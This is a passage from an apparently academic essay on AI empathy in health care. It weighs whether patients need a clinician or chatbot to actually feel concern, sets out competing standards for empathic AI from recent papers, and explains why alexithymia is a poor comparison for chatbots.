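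All three benefits depend on what the patient perceives. A doctor who convincingly appeared worried but felt nothing might get the same results, so the studies don't show that the feeling itself is necessary. This dependence on perception is still a difficulty for AI, because patients who know they are talking to a machine may not believe it is worried, and hiding that it is a machine would be deceptive. Researchers could measure how much this matters by giving patients accurately labelled support from an AI or a clinician, then recording what they disclose and whether they take their medicine.

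*Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* (2024) calls it untruthful for an AI to sound as if it shares an experience. A chatbot can avoid some of this deception by saying that a diagnosis sounds frightening without claiming to be frightened. It can also say that it can't share feelings as humans do, as ChatGPT told Inzlicht and colleagues.

More recent papers disagree about the standard to apply. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* (2026) argues that health care usually requires people only to understand a patient's feelings and communicate that understanding, so requiring an AI to feel is a stricter standard. AI could plausibly meet the usual one. *Why care resists coding* (2026) argues that care is more than this, because it is an embodied relationship in which both sides are vulnerable. The paper objects mainly to AI that replaces human contact in care, and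 less to AI that assists a clinician who remains answerable to the patient. The point about answerability doesn't depend on feelings, since even an AI that shared a patient's fear couldn't take responsibility for a missed diagnosis the way a doctor does.

The standard probably has to vary with the task. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (Schaich Borg and Read, 2024) compares three medical uses and concludes that each needs a different set of empathic abilities. For example, a program that sorts emergency calls has to detect panic, but a caller waiting for an ambulance has little reason to mind whether the program shares it, while a dying patient who wants company may mind very much whether a program shares their feelings.

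### Where the comparison with alexithymia fails

Alexithymia is a poor comparison for a chatbot, even if the chatbot recognises a user's emotion without sharing it. Researchers generally take people with alexithymia to have feelings that they identify poorly, whereas a chatbot names and describes feelings fluently but may not have any. Evidence about alexithymia therefore can't show what an AI lacks, and we can learn little about people with alexithymia from an AI's test scores. The TAS-20 would be meaningless for a chatbot, because an answer to "I have feelings that I can't quite identify" assumes that there are feelings to identify. People with alexithymia can also be hurt or comforted, even when they struggle to describe it.

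The comparison does help separate Perry's two arguments. Suppose a man with severe alexithymia spends the night at the hospital with a friend whose child is ill. He has worked out that she must be terrified, but he feels little of her terror and isn't sure what to say. If people value empathy mainly because someone shares their feelings, his visit should be worth less to her than one from someone who feels more. If they value it mainly for the effort and what the effort predicts, his visit should be worth at least as much, and perhaps more because it is harder for him.

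Researchers can't separate these explanations by studying an AI's replies alone, because the AI may lack both the shared feeling and the effort. They could ask people to rate human helpers who differ in how much they share the feeling and how much effort they make. If effort mattered most, people could value an AI's sympathy less without having to devalue comfort from friends with alexithymia to be consistent.
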